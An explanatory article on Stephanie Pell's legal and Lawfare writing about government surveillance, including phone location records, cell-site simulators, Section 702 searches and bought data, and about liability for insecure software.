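# Stephanie Pell's Lawfare work on surveillance, software security and AI

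## Pell's legal career and surveillance research before Lawfare

Stephanie Pell is an American lawyer and former federal prosecutor and congressional counsel who writes about government surveillance and computer security. In October 2021 she became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and a senior editor of Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. For Lawfare she writes articles, some with co-authors, and interviews other specialists for podcasts. Most of this work is about what data the government may obtain and who should be held responsible for insecure software. AI comes up mainly in a 2023 interview. Pell had already raised several of the concerns behind this work in law-review articles before 2021, usually written with computer scientists.

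Pell came to surveillance law as a prosecutor. According to the CV that Brookings posted in February 2024, she handled immigration, fraud and narcotics cases in Miami, then spent five years in the Justice Department's counterterrorism section. She was a lead prosecutor of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom the government had held as an "enemy combatant" before charging him in an ordinary court. From July 2009 to December 2010 the department lent her to the House Judiciary Committee. There she was lead counsel on reauthorizing the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, and on reforming the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which governs how US investigators obtain communications and related records. After three years of consulting, she joined the US Military Academy at West Point in 2014 and designed its first course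 in cyber ethics. Her biography from those years at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists the tension between helping the police and making communications networks more secure as her particular interest.

### The law on a phone's location history

Suppose the police want to know where a suspect's phone was last month. The phone company kept a log of the nearby cell towers the phone registered with throughout the month.

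The Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches and seizures, is the main limit on government surveillance. If obtaining the log counts as a search, the police generally need a warrant, and a judge will issue one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. But courts have also made a rule, the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company or another person. The suspect's phone gave its position to the phone company. On that reasoning the police are not searching the suspect at all when they ask the company for the log. ECPA then supplies a statutory rule where the Constitution supplies none: one of its parts, the Stored Communications Act, lets investigators get stored records with a court order that takes less than probable cause. (In 2018 the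 Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States*, and the police now generally need a warrant for a week or more of such history. Pell's main articles on the subject are older than that.)

Live phone tracking is harder to classify under the law. Pell and Soghoian (2013) explain in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap* that ECPA set no standard for it. A 1994 statute said only that a pen-register order, a weak kind of court order, was not enough by itself. The Justice Department therefore combined that order with another weak one and called the result sufficient. Some magistrate judges accepted this "hybrid", while others insisted on a warrant. Higher courts seldom settled the matter because judges seal these orders and often gag the company that receives them, which leaves the government as the only party likely to appeal.

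Pell's co-author, Christopher Soghoian, was then a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He and Pell also point to a lack of data on location surveillance. In 2012 the carrier Sprint disclosed that it had received 196,434 court orders for location information in five years. Congress had no such figures in 2010, when it was considering ECPA reform with Pell as lead counsel.

### Cell-site simulators and the case against secrecy

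A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after one model, collects data directly from phones, without the phone company's involvement. Phones register with the strongest tower on their network. The simulator imitates a tower and sends a stronger signal than the real ones, so every nearby phone registers with the simulator and transmits its unique serial number. The operator can then work out where each signal comes from, even through the walls of a house. Some models can also capture calls and texts. Harris, the StingRay's manufacturer, offered software for this in a 2008 price list, though Pell and Soghoian knew of no public evidence on whether the police used it.

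A StingRay is most useful against someone who keeps changing disposable phones. Agents can see the suspect but do not know which number to ask a carrier about. They switch on the device near the suspect in different places and look for the serial number that turns up each time. In one Chicago case, agents did this at three locations. Only the operator knows the device was used, so the carrier, which has lawyers and can resist an overbroad request, has no chance to object. This troubled Pell and Soghoian as much as the collection of bystanders' data did.

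Before 2001, the Justice Department held that no law forbade the device, so agents did not need a judge's approval. The PATRIOT Act then widened the definition of a pen register, originally a device that records the numbers a phone dials, and the department began advising prosecutors to get a pen-register order. A judge must grant the order if the government certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation, without reviewing the facts behind the certification. Pell and Soghoian concede that the statute can be read this way, but object that no legislator reading it would have guessed that it covered a fake cell tower. They wanted a formal way for Congress to learn what new surveillance tools the police were using and on what legal theory.

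*Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (Pell and Soghoian, 2014) turned from privacy to security. It begins with the old mistake of letting early mobile phones send calls unencrypted, so that anyone with a radio scanner could listen in. Congress outlawed the sale of new scanners that could pick up the calls, but did nothing about the millions already in people's hands or the missing encryption.

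They argue that the country was making the same mistake with digital phones, and the argument goes in steps:

1. Simulators work because phone networks have flaws. A phone using 2G, the oldest digital standard, cannot check that a tower is genuine, as Mayer (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer*, told a House subcommittee. The cipher that AT&T and T-Mobile still used on their 2G networks dated from 1988, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Secret No More*, a summary of the article, and researchers had shown critical flaws in it more than a decade earlier.
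2. Anyone with the right equipment can exploit those flaws. Price had kept the equipment in government hands, but hobbyists could now build an interception device for about $1,500, roughly one per cent of the price of a StingRay.
3. US agencies nevertheless treated almost everything about the technology as secret, down to its name. That kept the flaws out of public debate and helped to leave them unrepaired.
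4. Foreign spies and criminals could therefore use the same flaws against Americans. Congress and regulators should have the networks fixed, even if the police lose some use of their own devices.

In defense of secrecy, Bradley Morrison, who headed the FBI's team for this technology, said that public disclosures had made it "essentially useless for future investigations" and that further disclosures could leave the FBI unable to protect the public from terrorism. A federal court took a similar view in the case of Daniel Rigmaiden, a man accused of tax fraud whom agents had located using a StingRay. In a passage that PrivacySOS quotes, the court declined to order disclosure because it would help "adversaries of law enforcement to evade detection". Local police had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and in 2014 federal marshals seized StingRay records from the police in Sarasota, Florida, after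 the ACLU had asked to see them.

Pell and Soghoian reply that the secret was already out. This is surely true for foreign intelligence services, and Harris's price list was on the open web. It is less clearly true for an ordinary fugitive, who may have heard of StingRays without knowing how or when the police use them. Secrecy could still have some value against that person even after foreign governments had bought simulators. Pell and Soghoian argue more convincingly that preserving whatever value remains is disproportionate because it leaves every phone user vulnerable. The police would also lose less than Morrison suggests, since a carrier could still track a known phone on a repaired network under a court order. They would mainly lose the ability to identify a phone they do not yet know about, which would matter in cases like the Chicago one.

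Four years after the article, Bajak (2018) reported in *APNewsBreak* that the US government had publicly acknowledged apparent rogue simulators in Washington for the first time. A contractor for the Department of Homeland Security had picked up the signals during a 90-day pilot in early 2017. Private security companies had reported similar finds from sweeps near the White House and the Supreme Court in 2014. Aaron Turner, who took part in those sweeps, said that every embassy "worth their salt" had a simulator, but HeraldNet's *US suspects that devices eavesdrop on cellphones all over DC* adds that he did the sweeps partly to attract business. All of these devices were only suspected, but the acknowledgement gives some support to the article's claim that outsiders were using simulators, because the government had previously avoided the subject.

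The third step is the weakest. Schneier (2017), in *Surveillance and Our Insecure Infrastructure*, goes beyond the charge of secrecy and alleges that the FBI and the National Security Agency pressed standards bodies not to build in strong security. If so, the government's interest in surveillance did help to keep networks weak. Senator Ron Wyden instead blamed the carriers. Gizmodo's *FCC Urged to Enforce Strict 5G Security Standards* reports a letter in which he wrote that they had ignored known flaws for decades, partly because customers cannot compare phone companies' security. Later events fit Wyden's account rather well. Secrecy may have delayed repair, but Mayer was still describing the 2G flaw to Congress as a live danger in 2018, after a congressional investigation of StingRays had been published by the end of 2016.

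The rule for the police did change. According to Benton's *Police Use of Phony Cellphone Towers Needs to be Reined In*, federal agencies had often used simulators without warrants until they tightened their policies in September and October 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) then called for Congress to adopt a single national framework. According to Pell's CV, that report and three federal appeals courts cited the 2014 article. A warrant rule doesn't protect people from foreign spies with the same equipment, however, and that half of the problem got less attention, although the article had put it first.

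### Two articles from 2017

Pell wrote *It's Too Complicated* with three computer scientists, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Susan Landau, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in 2017. The third-party doctrine and much of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act depend on a distinction between the content of a communication and the data used to deliver it. *It's Too Complicated* argues that the internet has destroyed this distinction (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2016).

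The distinction comes from two Supreme Court cases about telephones. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the court held that listening to a call is a search and needs a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held that recording the numbers a person dials is not a search, because the caller voluntarily gives them to the phone company. The distinction soon became harder to apply. In the 1980s, customers of cheap long-distance services dialled a local number, then an account code, then the number they wanted. To the local company, everything dialled after the local number was part of the call's content.

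This happens all the time on the internet. Data travels in layers, each wrapped inside another, and a machine handling one layer carries what is inside without examining it. Pell and her co-authors call this unexamined data "architectural content". An email, for example, has a sender's address on its electronic envelope and another in the "From:" line inside the message, and the two can differ. The inner line looks like an address to the reader, but the system that delivers the mail doesn't examine it. A web address directs a request to the right page, but it may also contain the words somebody typed into a search box. So whether a piece of data is content can depend on where in the network an investigator collects it, and the police may need a warrant at one point but only an order that is easier to get at another.

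The same complexity undermines the idea that users choose to share their data. Someone using a map service cannot easily tell which calculations happen on the phone and which on a company's servers, so it is odd to say that they voluntarily gave the company their position. Pell and her co-authors call voluntary conveyance an unsustainable legal fiction. Instead of proposing a new constitutional test, they give judges a series of questions. The judge should first ask exactly what the order will collect, and whether that is only dialling, routing, addressing or signalling information held by a third party. If it is not, the judge should ask whether the government's equipment can collect only that information. If it cannot, the judge should ask for legal argument on whether a warrant or a wiretap order is necessary. This is practical advice, but it places a good deal of technical work on magistrates,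 who usually hear from the government alone.

Pell's other article of 2017, written with the army officer James Finocchiaro, returned to the trade-off in the StingRay work. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner did not intend. When a government agency discovers one, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying or police work. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to OODA Loop, disclosure protects everyone who uses the product, while secrecy can help the government gather intelligence and disrupt an adversary.

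Pell and Finocchiaro called the process an "ethical imperative" in their title and proposed using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to aid it. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky explain in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* that the system exists because companies each rated flaws in their own way, which made the results hard to compare. A shared score would give officials a more consistent measure of the harm that keeping a flaw secret might do, but they would still have to judge the value of the intelligence, which is the harder part. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of May and June 2017 both exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and Gaudion cites them in *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* to argue for closing the process's loopholes and adding oversight.

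### The Lawfare post and the Palantir council

Lawfare published recommendations of this research before Pell joined. Rosenzweig (2014), in *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore*, recommended the StingRay article, and Landau (2017), in *It's Too Complicated*, recommended the article on internet data.

Little is on the public record about what Pell did as senior editor. Lawfare credits her as the host of podcast interviews. Its biography of her gives the title of senior editor but lists no article by another writer that she edited, so the title is weak evidence of her views on anything she did not sign. She presumably gave up the position between February 2024, when her CV listed it as current, and September 2026, when her Brookings profile listed it under past positions without an end date. She remains a Brookings fellow.

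The CV also lists her as a member of Palantir's Advisory Council on Privacy and Civil Liberties from November 2013 "to Present". The Brookings profile does not mention the council, and it is unclear whether she still belongs to it. The connection is relevant to her work because Palantir sells data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies, the kinds of institution whose powers she writes about. She still argued in 2014 that Congress should repair the flaws on which a favourite police device depended. But that device was at most the kind of product a competitor would sell, so the article does not show how she would write about software like Palantir's.

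## Government access to personal data and private cyber defense, 2022 to 2024

Most of Pell's earlier research was about when the police should have to get a warrant. The earliest Lawfare article on her CV, from June 2022, is about a kind of investigation in which she thought a warrant would do little good.

### Abortion investigations and the *Carpenter* decision

In May 2022, a leaked draft opinion showed that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right. Before the court did so in late June, Dellinger and Pell (2022) asked in *The Impotence of the Fourth Amendment in a Post-Roe World* what abortion investigations would look like in a country full of smartphones. Jolynn Dellinger teaches privacy law at Duke University.

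The paper opens with an invented woman, Jessica, who tells her friends that she miscarried at 11 weeks in a state that bans abortion. A roommate doubts her and reports her. The police get a warrant for her phone and find searches about abortion, a purchase of two drugs used both to end a pregnancy and to complete a miscarriage, and the date of her last period in a tracking app. Prosecutors use this evidence against her, and no one in the story violates search law.

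The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and a search with probable cause and a warrant normally counts as reasonable. Once a state makes ending a pregnancy a crime, intimate facts about a woman's body become evidence, and a judge who sees probable cause has little ground to refuse a warrant. Probable cause is also not hard to establish. ECPA lets investigators obtain some records with a subpoena or a court order that has a lower standard than a warrant. Dellinger and Pell suggest that even buying mason jars, aquarium tubing and syringes might count toward probable cause, because someone could use them to build a device for a home abortion.

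Dellinger and Pell find support in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 case that gave married couples the right to use contraceptives. Justice William O. Douglas asked whether the police should search marital bedrooms for signs of contraception, and called the idea repulsive. Because the police would usually have had a warrant for such a search, Dellinger and Pell read *Griswold* as suggesting that a state should not make something a crime if investigating it would be intolerable.

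This is a good argument against certain criminal laws. It is less clearly an argument about the Fourth Amendment, which has never protected people from a valid charge backed by good evidence. A supporter of abortion bans could say that the amendment works normally in Jessica's case. "Impotence" is also a strong word for a rule that still stops the police from searching the phone of every woman who miscarries. But Dellinger and Pell are right that the amount of evidence has changed. In 1965 the police would have had to enter the bedroom to get information, much of which phones and apps now record before anybody is a suspect.

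The Supreme Court had responded to that change in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location history without a warrant, relying on the third-party doctrine. The court held that getting seven days or more of this history from a phone company is a search. Its reasoning may reach much further than its holding, because it looked at what the data reveals as well as at who holds it. Pell, following the law professor Paul Ohm, lists what a court must now examine:

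- how deeply revealing the information is;
- how much it covers, in depth and breadth;
- whether its collection is automatic and inescapable.

Many records besides phone locations could meet that description, but in 2022 nobody knew which ones courts would add. Dellinger and Pell were particularly worried about geofence orders, which require a company such as Google to identify every phone that was near a given place at a given time. An order covering an underground clinic would identify both patients and staff. Google insisted on a warrant, but it was unclear whether the Constitution required one. Even a favourable ruling might come too late to help a particular defendant, since courts often admit evidence that the police gathered in good faith under the older law.

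The Supreme Court has since filled part of this gap. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held that the police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from a provider, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026). The geofence warrant in that case dated from 2019.

Dellinger and Pell offer few remedies. They pass on advice about private browsers and encrypted messages but doubt that it will be enough. Matt Blaze, the computer scientist who had written with Pell in 2017, kept some disposable phones as an exercise and found that making them hard to trace took almost everything he knew about security. People with less money or technical knowledge would do worse. Forty-two Democrats in Congress had asked Google to stop keeping location data it did not need, but Dellinger and Pell think this would help only a little. They blame Congress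 for never passing a general privacy law or updating ECPA. They also point out that the police can avoid the warrant question by buying location data from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information.

### The "blind spot" in American networks

A month later Pell took up a complaint that the need for warrants slowed the response to foreign hackers. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, had told Congress in 2021 about a "blind spot". He was describing foreign hackers who would rent space on an American server, attack from there and shut down their operation before anyone could get a warrant. Nakasone did not want his own agencies to spy inside the United States, but he implied that some domestic agency might need new powers.

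In *Cybersecurity, the ECPA, Carpenter, and Government Transparency* (July 2022), Pell argues that neither Congress nor the public can judge this claim, because the government does not explain how it interprets its existing powers. ECPA gives investigators no authority to demand data in bulk or to monitor private networks as a precaution. But a phone company may sell records other than the content of messages to a data broker, which may then sell them to the government. ECPA also does not cover firms that carry internet traffic for other companies and do not serve the public.

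*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2022 that the government was obtaining bulk logs of which computers connected to which. If so, the government might already have been buying data that filled part of the blind spot. Pell complained that she could not tell whether it was.

Pell had met this problem in 2010, when she was counsel to the House Judiciary Committee and was trying to write rules for location data. The committee had to piece together the Justice Department's position from possibly outdated manuals and whichever opinions magistrates had published. The effort failed, and the Supreme Court later decided *Carpenter*, which had consequences for the government far beyond phone locations. Pell warns that if the government avoids an open debate in Congress about the data it buys, it may likewise get a broad court ruling that it likes much less than a statute. She wants officials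 to explain their interpretations of the law publicly, but says she is not arguing that they need new powers.

The warning is sensible, but it depends on officials taking a long view. An agency quietly buying useful data has a reason not to start a debate, since Congress might end the purchases. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill then before Congress, was meant to end them. Transparency is therefore more likely to come from a requirement than from the government's own judgment of its interests, and the article doesn't propose such a requirement.

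### Microsoft in Ukraine

In *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict*, Pell (2022) turns to Microsoft's role in Ukraine's defense. Hours before Russian tanks entered the country in February 2022, Microsoft discovered Foxblade, a program for wiping the computers of Ukrainian ministries and banks. The company updated its virus detection and contacted Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, who helped it warn other countries. Pell treats this as an early sign of how much Ukraine would depend on private firms.

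Some of the most useful work was moving Ukrainian government data to the cloud. Ukrainian law had required the data to be kept on local servers, which were vulnerable to missile strikes. Ukraine changed the law days before the invasion, and Microsoft and other companies then helped move the central government's most important data. Microsoft also gave some of the credit for Ukraine's cyber defense to AI-based detection that could block malicious software the first time it appeared, without human intervention. Pell reports this in one sentence and says little else about AI in her four articles.

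Pell thinks this kind of role is unavoidable, because private companies own and run most of the networks. She worries that the government might undermine the arrangement. It could try to use the companies' customer data for other purposes, a danger Susan Landau had raised. It could leave companies to do the coordination between its own agencies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had complained that federal employees asked Microsoft for information because getting it from another agency was harder. Or the government could keep too many software flaws secret for its own hacking, a choice Pell and Finocchiaro had written about in 2017. A company that suspects its government of withholding flaws in its products has less reason to share what it finds.

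Microsoft had also become perhaps the main public source on Russian hacking in the war. In June 2022 it reported Russian intrusion efforts against 128 organisations in 42 countries outside Ukraine and judged 29 per cent of them successful. A dozen experts interviewed by the news site Cyberscoop criticised the report for lacking evidence. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected to its statement that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons in an assault on a nuclear power plant. Microsoft's evidence was that Russian hackers had been moving through the power company's network the day before troops attacked the plant, which does not establish that anyone coordinated the two.

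Pell concludes that a company in Microsoft's position must report in sober and precise language. This remedy is rather mild, because Microsoft sells the kind of cloud and security services that its report credited with protecting Ukraine. Careful wording would not remove that conflict of interest, which Pell does not discuss. The researchers she quotes wanted to see the data behind the claims, and publishing it would do more because other people could then check the claims.

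### Section 702 and a court order for searches

The best known subject of the four articles is Section 702, a provision Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the government's general procedures each year, but the agencies chose their own targets without a judge approving each one. They required American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages, including any that Americans had sent them. The FBI could later search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without going back to a court.

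This last step, which officials call a "US person query", caused most of the controversy. Pell (2023) wrote *A Pound of Flash* three months before the law was due to expire, when the Biden administration opposed any requirement for court approval of these searches. She accepted that Section 702 had saved lives, but thought the administration would lose it by refusing to compromise.

Part of her case was political. When she worked on surveillance law for House Democrats in 2009, Republicans were reliable votes for the Justice Department. By 2023, many of them distrusted the FBI. Jim Jordan and Jerry Nadler, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, both thought major reform was needed, though they agreed on almost nothing else.

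The FBI had also broken the rules repeatedly. The surveillance court had documented improper searches connected with the George Floyd protests of 2020, the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. A presidential advisory board found that intentional misconduct was "exceedingly rare", and reports attributed most violations to FBI staff misunderstanding the standard for a search. Pell takes this as a reason for a simpler rule that agents must always ask a court, which would leave them less to misunderstand than a complicated internal policy does.

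Pell would have Congress require a court order for every search about an American, but not necessarily a warrant. A warrant requires probable cause, and it is hard to decide what the government should have to show probable cause to believe. In a criminal case, it must show probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and for a FISA wiretap, that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Neither standard fits every legitimate national-security search, so Congress could write one or more new standards, including a lower one for cases where probable cause would be impractical. Pell would also add emergency exceptions and money for the extra work. She wanted the administration to help draft the legislation instead of criticizing other people's bills, and she told Congress to accept that the FBI would sometimes fail to get an order it wanted.

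Supporters of a full warrant requirement base their case on how the messages were collected. The government can target foreigners it does not suspect of wrongdoing, so an American's contact with a target may be innocent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the government would have needed a warrant or an individual FISA order to set out to collect that American's messages, but can search for them afterwards without either. Some judges have accepted that such a search needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court supported this argument in 2019, and a trial judge in the same case did so in December 2024. The surveillance court has rejected it.

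Opponents of a warrant rule argue that because the government already holds the messages lawfully, looking at them is not a new search. Pell also fairly reports the practical objection that the FBI may need to search quickly, or at a stage when it cannot yet show probable cause about anyone. Gerstell (2026) argues in *FISA Section 702 Isn't Broken* that recent statutory reforms are working and further change is unnecessary. Defenders often cite the value of the programme as a whole. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. But that figure covers all collection under Section 702, and searches for Americans are only one use of it, so the figure is little help in judging how much harm a warrant rule would do.

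Pell's middle position answers the practical objection better than the constitutional one. If the Fourth Amendment does require probable cause, a court order issued on a lower standard is not enough. A lower standard could also make the order for Section 702 searches as much of a formality as the pen-register order that she and Soghoian criticised in earlier work. Her proposal would need a judge who actually examines the facts, and she does not specify the standard.

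In April 2024 Congress renewed the law for two years and put new limits on the FBI, but it did not require a warrant. The Biden administration had opposed an amendment that would have required one, even though it made exceptions for imminent threats to life, consent and known signatures of cyberattacks. Pell was right that the FBI would have to accept limits, but the administration did not have to make the concession she thought necessary.

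Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Pell could not have foreseen the immediate cause. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Collection has continued. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of it in March 2026, and *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders already in force last until they expire, which Sledge says will be on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

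The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want Section 702 of FISA renewed before the new Congress begins in January. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups that oppose including the renewal in the annual defense bill. Congress had not settled the matter as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

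### Bought data and AI

None of this affects data that the government buys. Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, who opposed the quick renewal, wanted Congress to require a warrant and ban purchases of Americans' data from brokers. Reason (2026) describes a House bill by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, that combined both measures, though Biggs later backed away from his original position under pressure.

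Pell returned to government purchases of private data in December 2023, when she interviewed Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, for the Lawfare podcast. Tokson had found that government lawyers mostly considered buying data a valid way to avoid the Fourth Amendment. *Matthew Tokson on Government Purchases of Private Data* (Pell, Tokson and Patja, 2023) covers the two main arguments for that view, Tokson's replies, and his recommendations to courts, legislators and agencies.

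Pell had already set out much of the disagreement in a July 2022 article. Orin Kerr, another law professor, argued that the government needs no warrant to buy a company's business records, because the company creates and controls them and can consent to a search by selling them. Tokson replied that the government should get a warrant before buying sensitive data, because the data is "hardly publicly available or exposed" and in many cases the people it describes never meaningfully agreed to its collection. Pell did not take a side in the article.

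*Carpenter* does not settle the question. In that case too, the phone company had created and controlled the records, and the court still protected the customer, which supports Tokson's argument. But the company had handed over the records under an order, so the court did not have to decide what a voluntary sale would mean. *Chatrie* also concerned data that the police had forced a company to disclose. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes the result as a shift from asking whether there is probable cause to asking whether there is money for the purchase.

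Legislation would be the more direct answer. In March 2026 Lawfare published a set of proposals for updating ECPA, which Pell edited with Richard Salgado, a former director of law enforcement and information security at Google. One of them, Dempsey's *Beyond Carpenter* (2026), would require the government to get a warrant for all mobile location data, including data it buys. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, argues that without legislation the *Chatrie* ruling may be the most protection the courts will give.

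Pell and Salgado's contribution to the series discusses AI briefly. The government can sometimes compel a provider to disclose stored messages without a warrant, for instance when they are more than 180 days old. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose requiring a warrant for all such content, and they say the old exceptions are even less suitable for AI. In a Brookings follow-up the next month, *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), they name OpenAI among the providers covered by the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). These remarks are about what people store with AI companies, not the government's use of AI on data it has bought.

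The second connection is an inference from Pell's work, not a claim she makes. A broker's file of phone locations may contain no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to somebody who lives there. An analyst needs some time to work this out for one person. Large AI models can do it for many people at much lower cost, and combine the results with their purchases and public posts. This matters to the legal argument because Kerr allowed that a stricter rule might be justified if buying records became a substitute for the detailed surveillance in *Carpenter*, and cheaper analysis makes buying records a closer substitute.

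Surveillance of Americans was also one of the issues in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government refused any restrictions. Such assurances would have covered only Anthropic's models, whereas a warrant rule like Dempsey's would apply to the location data whichever company's model the government used to analyse it.

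## Software liability and security by design, from 2023

Warrant rules restrain the government but not the criminals and foreign spies who get data by breaking into software. For decades, American policy left software users to bear most of the damage from these break-ins. On 2 March 2023, the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that proposed making software companies pay for more of that damage. Pell and Eugenia Lostri, a technology-policy fellow at Lawfare, wrote about the strategy the same day.

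*The Biden-Harris Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (Lostri and Pell, 2023) mostly summarizes the strategy's five parts. Lostri and Pell gave the proposal on software liability one paragraph, but called it "a strong move". They quoted the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, who had described liability for bad code as "the third rail of cybersecurity policy. Touch it and you die." Because only Congress could change the law, they considered the outcome "far from certain", and they expected some opposition from industry. They thought the strength of that opposition would depend on the design of the strategy's promised safe harbor, a protection from liability for those who follow specified practices.

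If attackers exploit a flaw in a company's accounting software and stop its business for a week, the company can seldom recover the loss from the software's maker, because the licence almost always disclaims responsibility for security. The maker therefore gains by releasing early and loses little if the product is unsafe. Administration officials called this a market failure. Jen Easterly, who then led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), complained that the burden fell on consumers and small organisations, which know least about the threat and are least able to protect themselves.

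### How secure is secure enough

In January 2024 Pell interviewed Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who has also written about attacks on AI systems and who later proposed a warrant rule for purchased location data. Dempsey had just published the first paper in Lawfare's series on security by design, the policy of making software producers build security in from the start instead of leaving the burden to users. *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) starts from a point most people in the debate accept, which is that nobody can write perfectly secure software, so a maker should be liable only when its product is unreasonably insecure.

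That requires a standard of care, the level of caution below which the law can hold a maker liable for harm. In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) compare software makers with doctors. A bad outcome alone does not make doctors liable; they must have failed to show the skill of a reasonably prudent doctor. Software has no single accepted standard, while medicine's is fairly settled.

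Pell asked Dempsey to go through the existing kinds of liability and explain where each falls short.

Under warranty law, anyone who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for ordinary use. But software companies usually license their products instead of selling them, courts disagree about whether software is a good or a service, and sellers can usually cancel the promise with words like "as is". Congress could fix these problems by statute, but judges would still have to decide when a program with some flaws is fit for ordinary use, and Dempsey says no one really knows what that means for software.

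Trey Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, prefer to make software makers liable for negligence. A customer would have to show that the maker was careless, and Herr and his colleagues acknowledge that someone must first define how much care is enough.

**Product liability.** Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham Law School want courts to examine the product itself. The maker would be liable for a design defect if it rejected a reasonable, safer alternative and the product was unreasonably dangerous as a result. Dempsey likes that nobody has to reconstruct who said what in the maker's internal emails. He objects that the test depends entirely on the word "reasonable", and that a jury doesn't have to explain why it found a product unreasonably dangerous, so other companies learn little from the verdict.

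So each route raises the question Dempsey poses in *Standards for Software Liability*, "How buggy is too buggy?" Earlier in the interview, Pell had asked what harm there would be in letting courts answer it case by case, as they often do. Dempsey replied that courts had spent decades doing this for cars before the government set safety standards. He added that lawsuits are expensive and that he would rather companies spent the money on engineers. He also thinks software makers deserve to know the rules in advance.

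Official guidance on secure development does not supply those rules either. The best known is a framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2022. Developers who follow it identify the risks to their software, address them and keep records. A developer that underestimates the risks can follow every step and still release a dangerous product. Dempsey therefore wants at least part of the standard to apply to the finished software.

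### Dempsey's three parts

Dempsey proposes federal legislation, which businesses would mainly enforce by suing their suppliers. It has three parts:

- a floor, meaning a list of known and avoidable flaws that make the maker liable almost automatically;
- a design-defect test, borrowed from product liability, for flaws that are not on the list;
- a safe harbor for makers who followed sound development practices and still missed a flaw that was hard to detect.

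In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) divides flaws more simply into easy ones the maker should have found, hard ones it could not reasonably have found, and those in between.

To define the floor, Dempsey would start from a list of common types of software mistake kept by the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works mostly for the federal government. Researchers record about 25,000 new vulnerabilities a year, each in a particular product, but many come from the same few mistakes. MITRE had catalogued 934 types by early 2024. It also ranks the most dangerous, and Dempsey estimates that nearly half of those on the ranking have been there every year since it began in 2019. He uses this to answer people who say that software changes too fast for any list. When Pell asked who should choose the entries, he named CISA, after public consultation, and hoped the agency would resist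 companies that wanted a weaker list.

A hypothetical example makes the proposal easier to judge. A company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and thieves steal patient records in three separate attacks.

In a hypothetical case, a company ships every copy of its software with the same administrator password. Thieves find the password in an online manual and use it to log in to a clinic that never changed it. The minimum standard for liability prohibits default passwords, so the clinic has to show only that the software had one, that the thieves used it, and what the theft cost. The company can't defend itself by proving that it trained its programmers well.

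At another clinic, the thieves get into a receptionist's old email account and find a password-reset link. The link still works because the company never made its links expire. If CISA has not put this mistake on the list, the clinic must persuade a court that the company had a reasonable alternative. The clinic has a strong case, since making the links expire after an hour would have cost almost nothing.

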